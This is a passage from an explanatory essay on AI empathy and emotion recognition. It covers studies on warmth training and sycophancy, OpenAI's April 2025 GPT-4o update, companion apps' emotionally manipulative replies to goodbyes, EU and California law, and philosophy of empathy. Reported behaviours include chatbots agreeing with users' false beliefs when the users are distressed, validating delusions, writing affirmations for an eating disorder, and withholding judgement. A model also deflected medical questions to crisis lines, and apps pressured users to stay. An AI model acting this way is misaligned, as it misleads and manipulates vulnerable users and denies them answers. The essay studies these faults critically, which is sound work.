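In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, arguing that the study lacked a model trained on the same conversations with their original replies. They trained three small models that way, using 15,870 conversations from the same source, and all three got worse at several tasks. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65%, the same drop as after training on warm replies. DeepSeek's mathematics score fell from 82% to 55%, a larger drop than after training on warm replies. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, rambling chats and short factual questions.

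This is a serious objection to comparing a warm model only with its original. The cold models' results partly address it, because those models were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones without a comparable loss. But cold replies are also more concise, which may suit factual questions, so the cold models are not a perfectly neutral control. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only models of about 8 billion parameters, which further training may damage more easily.

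Their own results suggest that warmth still has a drawback. In a second experiment, they used 4,803 training examples that matched the tasks they later tested. They trained one version of each model to be warm in every task, and another to be direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm in emotional support. They tested honesty by measuring whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states.

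| Honesty score | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Using a warm tone everywhere lowered honesty in all three models, and matching the tone to the task always did better. So the 2025 study was right that warmth caused some of the damage, but it probably overstated how much.

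Shi and colleagues also found that emotion in a question does not always make answers worse. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after 1,664 questions. Every version of Llama and DeepSeek they tested became more honest under emotional pressure, but five of the six became less accurate in medical reasoning. The untrained Llama's accuracy fell the most, from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes referred upset people to crisis support instead of answering their medical questions.

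### How approval teaches a model to agree

The warmth study trained models by imitation. Its researchers suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human writing, so a model that learns to write warmly may also learn to avoid contradicting people. Anthropic's steering experiments are consistent with this explanation, since strengthening a model's "loving" vector made it endorse a user's delusion.

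Companies also train chatbots on user approval, which can produce the same fault more directly. A model writes several replies, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. If upset users prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree with users when they are upset.

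Suppose users tell a chatbot that coughing can stop a heart attack. The chatbot can correct them kindly or agree. The scores below are illustrative.

| | Quality signal | Approval, calm user | Approval, distressed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind correction | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agreement | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the correction earns more reward than agreement with both calm and distressed users. With a distressed user, the correction earns 0.74 and agreement earns 0.58. If approval makes up half of the reward, the correction earns 0.65 with everyone, while agreement earns 0.55 with a calm user and 0.70 with a distressed one. Training will therefore produce a model that corrects calm people and agrees with distressed ones, although nobody intended this. The model can do this only because it can tell them apart, so better emotion recognition makes the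 problem worse.

A reward for smiles has the same flaw. The scores in the table are based on the assumption that distressed people approve of agreement more than calm people do. This is plausible, but the experiments described here do not measure it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One real case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which reached all users on 25 April 2025. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT began to praise almost any idea uncritically, and users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

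By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. The model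 had flattered users generally, so the episode is better evidence about seeking users' approval than about responding to their distress. But OpenAI's list of harms included validating doubts, fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions, all of which depend on a user's mood.

OpenAI's automatic tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression, and it released the model. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal the problem, because users like a sycophantic model too easily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's written principles already had a section against sycophancy.

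Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release even when user data looked good, and give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let some users try versions early and promised to put more weight on long-term satisfaction. The focus on long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less with someone like Allan Brooks, whose delusion ChatGPT sustained for weeks.

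### Asking the same question in two moods

A tester can look for this fault by asking a factual question twice, once neutrally and once with a sentence that expresses sadness. The tone of the answer may change, and so may its length or the order in which it gives the facts. The facts themselves should not. For the hospital's assistant, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 200 medical questions with known answers, and write a false belief to go with each, such as "I think coughing can stop a heart attack."
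2. Ask each question with the false belief and a neutral sentence, then again in a new conversation with a sad sentence of the same length.
3. Have someone who sees only the answers, not the questions, mark whether each is correct.
4. Count the questions on which the two answers differ.

Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the assistant answers 24 correctly only in the neutral version and 8 correctly only in the sad version. The other 168 pairs give no information about the effect of sadness. If mood made no difference, the 32 differing pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Sadness therefore reduces this assistant's correct answers by about 16 in 200. Repeating the test without the false beliefs would show whether the assistant is agreeing with users' mistakes or is just less accurate when they are sad. *The Role of Emotional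 Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) also varies how strong the emotion is, which could reveal a model that stays accurate when users are mildly sad but not when they are in despair.

The neutral sentence matters because extra text can change an answer by itself. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) controlled for this when testing language models' advice in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*. Their simulated users wanted to make a rash decision, such as giving up an office job to write full time with 500 followers, about $75 a month from writing and six months' savings. Some gave the facts in one message, some spread them over several, and some did the latter while also expressing burnout or desperation. Another model then scored how strongly each reply encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100. The average score was 12.2 for one message, 18.6 for several messages and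 31.5 for several messages with emotion. The rise from 12.2 to 18.6 was not statistically significant, but the effect of emotion was.

| Model | Neutral user | Distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model without a significant change, and it tended to treat distress as a reason for more caution. Two of the three most expensive models were among those affected, so price was not a reliable guide.

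Some of the extra encouragement may have been reasonable, though. A man who doubts he can hold on in his job has given a reason to leave it that the neutral user has not. Shin and colleagues kept the financial facts the same, but a person's misery is also a fact about whether a job suits them. Factual questions avoid this problem, so a tester should start with them and have people judge whether any change in *advice* is justified.

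A test that counts only false agreement will miss cases where a model withholds its judgement. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models Reddit posts about personal conflicts, first as a stranger's account and then as the user's own. In one post, a juror hid that he knew the defendant and pushed for a conviction. When a model had judged the stranger to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgement from the user 28% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a note that the user had been lonely lately raised this rate by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and a note about distress raised it by 10.3. A note about joy raised it by 7.8, so the models were not reacting only to vulnerability.

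In a second set of posts, which stated controversial opinions, users' sadness or anger seldom led the models to agree with them. Instead, the models mostly stopped taking a position and either discussed a broader, safer theme or said only that the user's feelings were understandable. Such replies can look balanced, so graders should record whether the user got an answer at all.

A single exchange may also be too short to reveal sycophancy. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed each model over five messages, and 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply.

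### What has reduced the effect

FIGS shows that recent models still have this problem. With ordinary instructions, eight models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced this sharply in every model, but also made the models worse at responding to people. Pulipaka and colleagues measured how well models responded in a separate set of conversations, where a model failed if it ignored or distorted what users had shared about their feelings, or overrode their choices. The researchers also tested a third set of instructions, which told models to be firm about facts and proportionately warm.

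| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: failed the person | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: failed the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Firm and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The firm and warm instructions also roughly halved sycophancy in the two other models that received them, without making those models colder. A model can therefore acknowledge someone's fear without giving in to it. However, Pulipaka and colleagues wrote these instructions to score well on their own test, so the benefit may be smaller in other conversations. Even with the instructions, Gemini gave in about a quarter of the time.

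Training has helped less reliably. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, teaching Llama to vary its tone raised the share of replies that resisted sycophancy from 3.7% to 9.6%, a large relative gain, but about nine in ten replies were still sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues write that no training method is yet an established fix, and that even carefully filtered data can produce the fault. Claude Opus 4.8's result suggests that some developers have found a way to limit it, at least for rash decisions, but we can't tell from the test what they did.

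Li and colleagues recommend separating a reply's empathetic tone from the judgement it expresses. A hospital could try this by having its assistant first work out the medical answer from a version of the question with the emotional sentences removed. In a second step, the assistant would use the patient's state to choose the wording, the pace and whether to call a nurse, but could not change the answer. Removing the emotional sentences would fail when the feeling is part of the medical question, as when a patient asks whether her panic is a side effect of a drug, so the first step would have to keep any feeling the patient asks about.

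## Consent, manipulation and the law

OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o flatter its users. But a company can also exploit people's feelings deliberately, to keep them talking or to sell them something. Software that reads emotions accurately makes this easier.

In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina argues that emotion recognition can go wrong in two ways. A system can misjudge people's emotions because it knows too little about them, or it can know enough to predict what people do when they are angry or afraid, and steer them by provoking whichever emotion leads to the behaviour its owner wants. Farina expects technical progress, such as training a system on one person's everyday expressions, to reduce misjudgements, but concludes that the same progress may make manipulation possible.

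Farina follows the philosopher Michael Klenk in calling influence manipulation when someone acquires a belief, desire or emotion only because of an injustice. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous with lies and hiding his reasons for telling them. The injustice can also come from carelessness, as when someone spreads a story without caring whether it is true. But if you have told a friend that you would like to run more, though not alone, and she texts you one morning to suggest a run, she isn't manipulating you, because she influences you openly and towards a goal of your own.

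The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suitably designed AI systems can manipulate people's emotions.
2. Emotions influence how people deliberate, which includes checking their motives against their beliefs and desires.
3. So AI systems can interfere with people's deliberation.
4. People count as autonomous because they can deliberate in this way.
5. So AI systems can restrict people's autonomy.

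The premise about deliberation is easy to accept. On one theory, a moral judgement is an emotion and reasoning only justifies it afterwards, so whoever controls the emotion controls the judgement. On a weaker theory, emotions draw attention to what people value, so whoever controls them affects what people take into account. But music in a shop also affects deliberation and hardly takes away anyone's autonomy, so the argument depends on the injustice, such as a hidden purpose or a lack of consent. Farina accepts that some people would welcome an app that detected their anger rising and warned them, and claims only that manipulation is possible for some people in some cases. That possibility is a good reason to demand openness and consent, but not to stop reading emotions altogether.

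### Why accuracy helps a manipulator

A calculation like the one for the biopsy assistant shows how much a manipulator gains by reading emotions more accurately. Suppose that 20% of a companion app's users are lonely on a given evening. If the app begs a lonely user not to leave, she stays 10 minutes longer. Other users find the plea creepy and use the app 4 minutes less that week. These numbers are illustrative.

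Begging every user would lose the app an average of 1.2 minutes per user, so it does better not to beg at all. This is still true with an emotion reader that has a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, because begging only the users it flags as lonely loses 0.28 minutes per user. Lonely users are protected only while the app can't identify them reliably. With a detection rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2, begging the flagged users gains the app 0.86 minutes per user, and with a perfect reader it gains 2.

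An app can also misjudge and manipulate the same user. With the better of the two imperfect readers, the app begs 31 of every 100 users, and 16 of those 31 are not lonely.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Real apps do make such pleas. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and among some of the longest conversations more than half did. A farewell tells the app that a user is about to leave, and a company that earns money from advertisements or subscriptions has a reason to react.

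The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each of six popular companion apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for example because it complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that leaving would hurt it. They counted 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

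To test whether these answers work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply was slightly different in this experiment.

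| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

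All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, and enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to write more after the other replies. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

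The effects were brief, at most 82 extra seconds on average, and the participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye when told to. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a relationship. The effect of guilt may depend on one, and a user who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may find an appeal to guilt much harder to ignore.

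The hint is the most worrying reply. In the illustrative calculation, the app did not plead because pleading annoyed people, and the pleas in this study did make people want to stop using the app. But the hint kept people longest without increasing their desire to stop using it, so a company has little commercial reason to avoid hints.

However, the apps only had to recognise a goodbye, not an emotion, to send these replies. In the experiments, everyone in a group got the same reply whatever their mood. The study shows that emotional appeals can keep people chatting, but it didn't test whether appeals matched to a user's feelings work better. Researchers could test this by shuffling emotion readings between users, as in the hospital trial.

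### Whether the fault lies in the goal

An engineer might reply to Farina that the fault lies in the app's goal, not in its reading of emotions. An app that uses these readings to choose which users to plead with could instead use them to choose which users to encourage to phone a friend. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, made no manipulative appeals, which fits this reply. But it is only one app and may differ from the others in more than its goal.

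Reading users' emotions may still be harmful, even though the reply is right about what makes the plea wrong. In the calculation, the bad goal did no damage until the emotion reader was accurate enough. A goal is also easy to change. A new owner could make the app that recommends phoning a friend plead with users instead, and would inherit all its stored readings.

A harmful goal can also look innocent. Farina's main example is a recommender system, software that chooses what people see on a platform, whose task is to increase the time they spend there. If it learns that one man stays longer when he is angry, and which articles make him angry, it will show him those articles. Nobody programmed it to make him angry, and its owners may not know that it does. An inspector can more easily discover that an app uses the camera than find out what its software has learned to exploit, which is a practical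 reason for the law to restrict reading users' emotions as well as the goal.

### What the European Union forbids

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, fines for a breach can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

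The Act's preamble cites the limited reliability of these systems and their intrusiveness where one side has power over the other, as in workplaces and schools. These reasons match both halves of Farina's argument. More accurate recognition would remove only the objection about reliability.

Under the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger on the same calls. The ban also covers job interviews and school admissions. A school may not require its students to use a language app that reads emotions, though people may use the same app to learn at home. Some of the best trials of machine empathy tested tutors that watch students' faces for boredom or confusion, but European schools could not now adopt these tutors for ordinary lessons.

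The exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device, and "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression, even with good intentions. It may measure stress where stress would put a worker in specific danger, for instance from a machine or chemicals, but may not use the data to judge the worker's performance. The Commission also wants employers and schools to check whether a less intrusive method would serve the same purpose.

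The EU's legal definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from *biometric data*, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. Faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm count, but the content of written text does not. If the biopsy patient types "I'm fine", software that analyses those words falls outside the definition. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions. Detecting a smile does not count as emotion recognition, but inferring from it that someone is happy does. Barrett and colleagues' advice to report facial movements rather than emotions therefore also has a legal advantage.

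The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act's general definition mentions intentions as well as emotions, while the ban mentions only emotions, so it is unclear whether an employer may use video calls to predict who is about to resign. The Forum also asks whether the ban covers moods, or a meeting-transcription tool that can infer emotions as a side function.

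Data protection law fills some of the gaps. In 2022, before the AI Act was passed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, not biometric data.

### What the EU requires elsewhere

Outside work and education, the Act mostly permits emotion recognition but attaches duties to it. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses such a system professionally must inform the people exposed to it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives the examples of a wearable device that infers mood and a game that records players' expressions. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this duty has no grace period. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

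The Act also classes the permitted systems as high-risk, which will bring stricter duties such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

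In December 2026, a hospital in the EU could therefore use the biopsy assistant to detect fear in a patient's voice, as long as it told her. The ban does not protect her, because she is neither an employee nor a student of the hospital. If the microphone also picked up a nurse's voice, the hospital would have to make sure the nurse faced no adverse consequences as a result, and it could not use the assistant to monitor stress among its staff.

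Telling the patient about the system does not amount to getting her consent. Farina lists three ways in which consent can fail: people would refuse if asked, they do not know that a system is reading their emotions, or they know but do not understand what it predicts or why. The duty to inform addresses the second problem. It does not help people who would have refused, and according to the European Commission, the notice does not have to state the system's purpose. However, EU data protection law generally requires organisations to tell people why they process personal data, so the hospital would have to explain the purpose under that law.

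The restriction to biometric data leaves a larger gap. A companion app that infers from a user's messages that she is lonely, and uses this to time its requests that she stay, breaks neither the ban nor the duty to inform people about emotion recognition. The Act separately bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Keeping someone in a chat for another 82 seconds would hardly qualify, but doing so every night to a person who is neglecting her family might.

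There are reasons to leave text out of a ban on inferring emotion at work. Every chatbot has to process what users write to answer them, and a model that understands "my mother died on Monday" has already learned something about the writer's feelings. A ban on inferring emotion from text would be very hard to separate from a ban on understanding it. A rule on how companies may use the inference would suit text better.

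### Rules that require attention to distress

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates how companion chatbots respond to users. Companies may operate a companion chatbot only if they have a procedure to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and companies must publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how many such referrals they made. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

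Draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 go further. They would require providers of human-like AI services to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. If a user talks explicitly of suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also forbid companion services to obstruct users who want to leave, the problem that De Freitas and colleagues studied. A final version could change these terms.

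So a company may be barred from inferring emotions from people's faces in one place and required to respond to suicidal users in another. Suppose it sells an office assistant to an employer in Germany and a companion app in California. The office assistant may not infer from an employee's face or voice that he is depressed. If it did, it would be drawing a conclusion he never volunteered, on behalf of someone who can dismiss him. The companion app must be ready for a user who writes that she wants to die, but she has disclosed this herself, and the law requires only that the chatbot refer her to help.

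The company can obey both laws. If the German employee types that he wants to die, the assistant may give him a helpline number, because the ban does not cover text. In voice mode, it could presumably act on his words but not on the trembling in his voice. China's draft calls for continuous assessment of emotion, but would not obviously require more than text. The hardest case is a school that wants its cameras to identify suicidal students. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the ban might cover even this. The school could appeal to the safety exception, but the European Commission says the exception does not extend to detecting depression.

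### Before collecting a signal

These laws leave many decisions to designers, who should make them before installing a microphone. The designers of the biopsy assistant should first write down what it will do differently when it detects fear. If they cannot name an action, they have no reason to collect the signal. Once they have named one, they should look for a less intrusive way to decide when to take it. If patients are candid enough for a direct question to work better, the hospital should ask them instead of analyzing their voices.

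If voice analysis does help, the hospital has to decide when to seek consent. The evening before the biopsy is a bad time, because a frightened patient may agree just to end the conversation. The hospital could ask her when she books the appointment. The request should tell her what the assistant listens for, what it may do as a result and how often it is wrong, which a statement like "We use your voice to improve your experience" does not.

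Users need an easy way to refuse to have their emotions read. An assistant that explains things more slowly to anxious users could give the slow explanation to everyone who refuses, and it should not treat a refusal as a sign of anxiety. Refusal is harder to offer when a chatbot looks for signs of a crisis in text, since it cannot answer a message without reading it. The company can still let users choose what happens afterwards, such as whether it may alert a relative.

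To protect the patient's privacy, the assistant should delete the recording and its estimate of the patient's fear as soon as it has chosen an explanation. But the hospital cannot discover that the assistant misreads patients with Parkinson's disease unless it keeps some readings and compares them with what those patients say they felt. The hospital could keep readings only from patients who agree to take part in this test, delete them on a fixed date, and bar their use for billing, insurance or marketing.

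Designers should also ask who benefits when an assistant adapts to a user's emotions. Suppose a hospital loses money whenever a patient cancels a procedure, and its assistant learns to recognise hesitation and respond with reassurance. Some patients will be glad that it calmed their panic, but it will also have persuaded others to go ahead when they had good reasons to wait. The hospital could check for this by asking patients a month later whether they had made the decision they wanted, and by considering whether it would still pay for the software if more patients cancelled.

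## Whether reading emotions without feeling them is enough

A hospital could follow all of this advice and still have an assistant that feels nothing. Suppose its patients have agreed to the voice analysis and the assistant slows down when it detects fear. Some philosophers and psychologists would say it still lacks something a good nurse has, though they disagree about what that is and why it matters. Their reasons for not calling the assistant empathetic may not be reasons to avoid using it.

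### Whether empathy requires shared feeling

Misselhorn accepts that machines can be moral agents in a functional sense but holds that empathy requires feeling what another person feels. A machine that only recognises emotions and simulates a response would then resemble a psychopath, who reads people well but is unmoved by them. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, also ask whether machines with cognitive empathy alone would be "psychopathic". Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, write that "All machines by default are psychopaths."

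Philosophers disagree about whether empathy requires feeling what the other person feels. Schmetkamp (2020), in *Understanding A.I.*, describes a prominent definition that requires the empathiser to be in the same emotional state as the other person, or a similar one, and critics who reject this requirement. Whether reading emotions is enough also depends on how people understand one another. According to "theory theory", they apply general beliefs about how minds work, which a machine could do too. According to simulation theory, they imagine being in the other person's situation, let their own minds react and attribute that reaction to the other person. A machine could do this only if it had something like human reactions. Definitions used in health care are usually looser. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating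 that understanding, and points out that requiring a machine to feel is a stricter standard.

The four-step argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it concludes only that AI systems need to read emotional signs. If Misselhorn's definition is correct, the hospital should call its assistant a fear detector, but renaming it would not change how it treats anyone. Gonier and colleagues discuss psychopaths, but they still treat an accurate understanding of how an action affects someone's emotions as the minimum a moral machine needs. The comparison with psychopaths is still worth taking seriously, because psychopaths often harm people while understanding them.

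### What clinicians learn by sharing a feeling

Montemayor and colleagues also argue that a machine would miss things. They describe clinical empathy as imagining what a particular moment is like for a particular patient, guided by one's own emotional response. A consultation contains far more information than anyone can attend to, and they say this response helps the doctor notice what matters. For example, a patient might mention a headache, the car park and her daughter's wedding in June. A doctor who feels a pang when the patient mentions the wedding may realise that she is afraid she won't live to see it.

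They cite evidence that this kind of empathy improves care. Patients often drop an emotional hint first, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and tell the rest only if the doctor seems to grasp that it matters. They are also more likely to trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried about them, and trust is the best predictor of whether they follow the treatment. Patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised while giving the diagnosis coped better and looked more actively for treatment and support groups.

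A hospital can test whether an assistant would do worse in these respects. It could ask 400 patients in a confidential questionnaire whether they skip their tablets, then randomly assign half to discuss their treatment with a nurse and half with the assistant. Suppose 100 patients in each group admitted in the questionnaire to skipping tablets. If 60 of them tell the nurse and only 35 tell the assistant, that would support what Montemayor and colleagues say about disclosure, while the reverse result would count against it.

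The evidence is mixed. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that people often disclose more to virtual agents than to other people, because they worry less about being judged, and feel just as good afterwards. But people may be better than AI at keeping patients in treatment. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of internet-based therapy programs. Patients improved more and dropped out less when a therapist supported them, though not in every study. In one therapist-guided program, patients' relationship with the program predicted how much their symptoms improved, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they kept going.

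Montemayor and colleagues also take an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. People do not discover that they are sad by noticing that their heads are hanging. So, they argue, people do not understand others by matching an expression to their own and inferring the feeling behind it, whereas an AI system can only infer. This may describe people well, but it doesn't show that inference gives worse answers, since a nurse who senses fear immediately can be just as wrong as a program that infers it.

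Oddly, they say that the patient must experience receiving empathy, but that the giver need not experience anything. The giver only has to attend to the patient's emotions as they change. In a footnote they extend their objection even to conscious machines, which they think would still lack the motivation for such attention. A machine with feelings would therefore satisfy them only if it also wanted to help.

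### Reading a need without caring about it

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated an agent that knows what another needs but has no motive to provide it. Two agents each have an energy level that is either High or Low. One, the possessor, controls the food. At each step it can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the food, which sets its partner's energy to High. The partner cannot act. An agent that gets no food has a 10% chance per step of falling from High to Low, and the round ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

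The possessor learns to reduce a quantity called *drive*, which is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when its energy is High and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when it is Low. In one version, the possessor could observe its partner's energy, but only its own energy affected its drive. In another, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's:

*D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

Suppose the possessor is High and its partner is Low. The possessor can then expect the following drive after one step.

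| What counts towards the drive | Eat | Pass the food |
|---|---|---|
| Its own energy only | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its own energy and half of its partner's drive | 1.55 | 0.37 |

In simulations, agents that counted only their own energy learned to eat rather than pass food to a starving partner, even when they could see its energy level, because eating served them better. Agents that shared their partner's drive learned to pass food. If they couldn't see the partner's energy level, they fed it whether or not it needed food. If they could, they passed food more often when it was needed.

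The researchers then made the possessor infer its partner's energy from an outward expression. On a small grid where the possessor had to carry the food across, pairs survived an average of 356 steps when it only observed the expression and 2,625 steps when it also shared the drive.

The critics are therefore right that reading a need is not enough. But this result was nearly certain, because the observing agent's goal did not refer to its partner, so information about the partner was no use in choosing what to do. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a machine has to feel anything. Yoshida and Man call the shared drive affective empathy, but it is a term in the equation that sets the agent's goal. A designer could write a similar term for an agent with no energy level of its own to protect. Yoshida and Man did not test such an agent.

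### Whether a trained aim is care

Developers can give a machine the goal of helping people, either by writing it in or by training. The goal can count even though it came from outside, since a nurse's concern for patients also comes partly from parents, teachers and nursing school. Montemayor and colleagues raise a better objection, that a system without an intention to help could only "accidentally" care for people, even if its results matched those of someone who did intend to help.

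"Accidentally" could mean by luck, which a hospital can expose by testing the system on new and unusual cases, because luck does not last. It could also mean that the system acts well from the wrong motive. Misselhorn places explicit moral agents between Kant's person who acts from duty and his prudent merchant, whose self-interest happens to coincide with duty. The hospital should want to know how closely its assistant resembles the merchant.

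Cases where helping a patient and pleasing her require different actions can show which of the two an assistant aims at. If she believes that coughing stops a heart attack, an assistant that aims at her approval will agree, while one that aims at her good will correct her and hand her over to a nurse who can do more for her, even though this ends the conversation. The chatbots that gave sad users worse answers failed this sort of test, so current training does not reliably produce the right aim. Telling a model to care may not be enough either. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, the psychology researcher Roshni Lulla reports that chatbots readily adopt antisocial personalities when prompted to, but that strongly prosocial prompts leave them "kind of neutral".

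An assistant that passed every such test would have a functional version of empathic concern. Someone who thinks caring requires experience could still deny that the patient's welfare matters *to* the assistant, and no behavioural test would refute that. But the four-step argument is about choosing better actions, and for that purpose a trained aim is enough if the assistant still acts on it when doing so is inconvenient.

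### What psychopathy and autism suggest

Like Prinz, Kennett (2002) doubted that psychopaths' amoral conduct shows that morality requires empathy. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, she objected that autistic people are also said to lack empathy, yet it is not at all clear that they share the psychopath's amoralism. She concluded that moral agency depends on what Kant called reverence for reason, a concern to do what one ought because one ought to do it.

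If Kennett is right, a machine might be a moral agent without sharing anyone's feelings. But Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, replies that autistic people and psychopaths lack different things. In one study, parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough, they reacted and offered comfort just as often. In another study, autistic people had trouble inferring what people in photographs felt, but reacted with normal emotion once they knew. Psychopaths show the opposite pattern. A group of 25 understood story characters' mental states as well as 25 other people did, but psychopaths' bodies respond unusually weakly to distressed faces and voices.

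This evidence undermines Kennett's comparison and gives reason to doubt that emotion recognition alone will make a machine behave decently. It doesn't prove that psychopaths act as they do because they lack shared feeling, since they may differ from other people in other ways. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that their practical reasoning is impaired too, so a theory that bases morality on reason can also explain their conduct.

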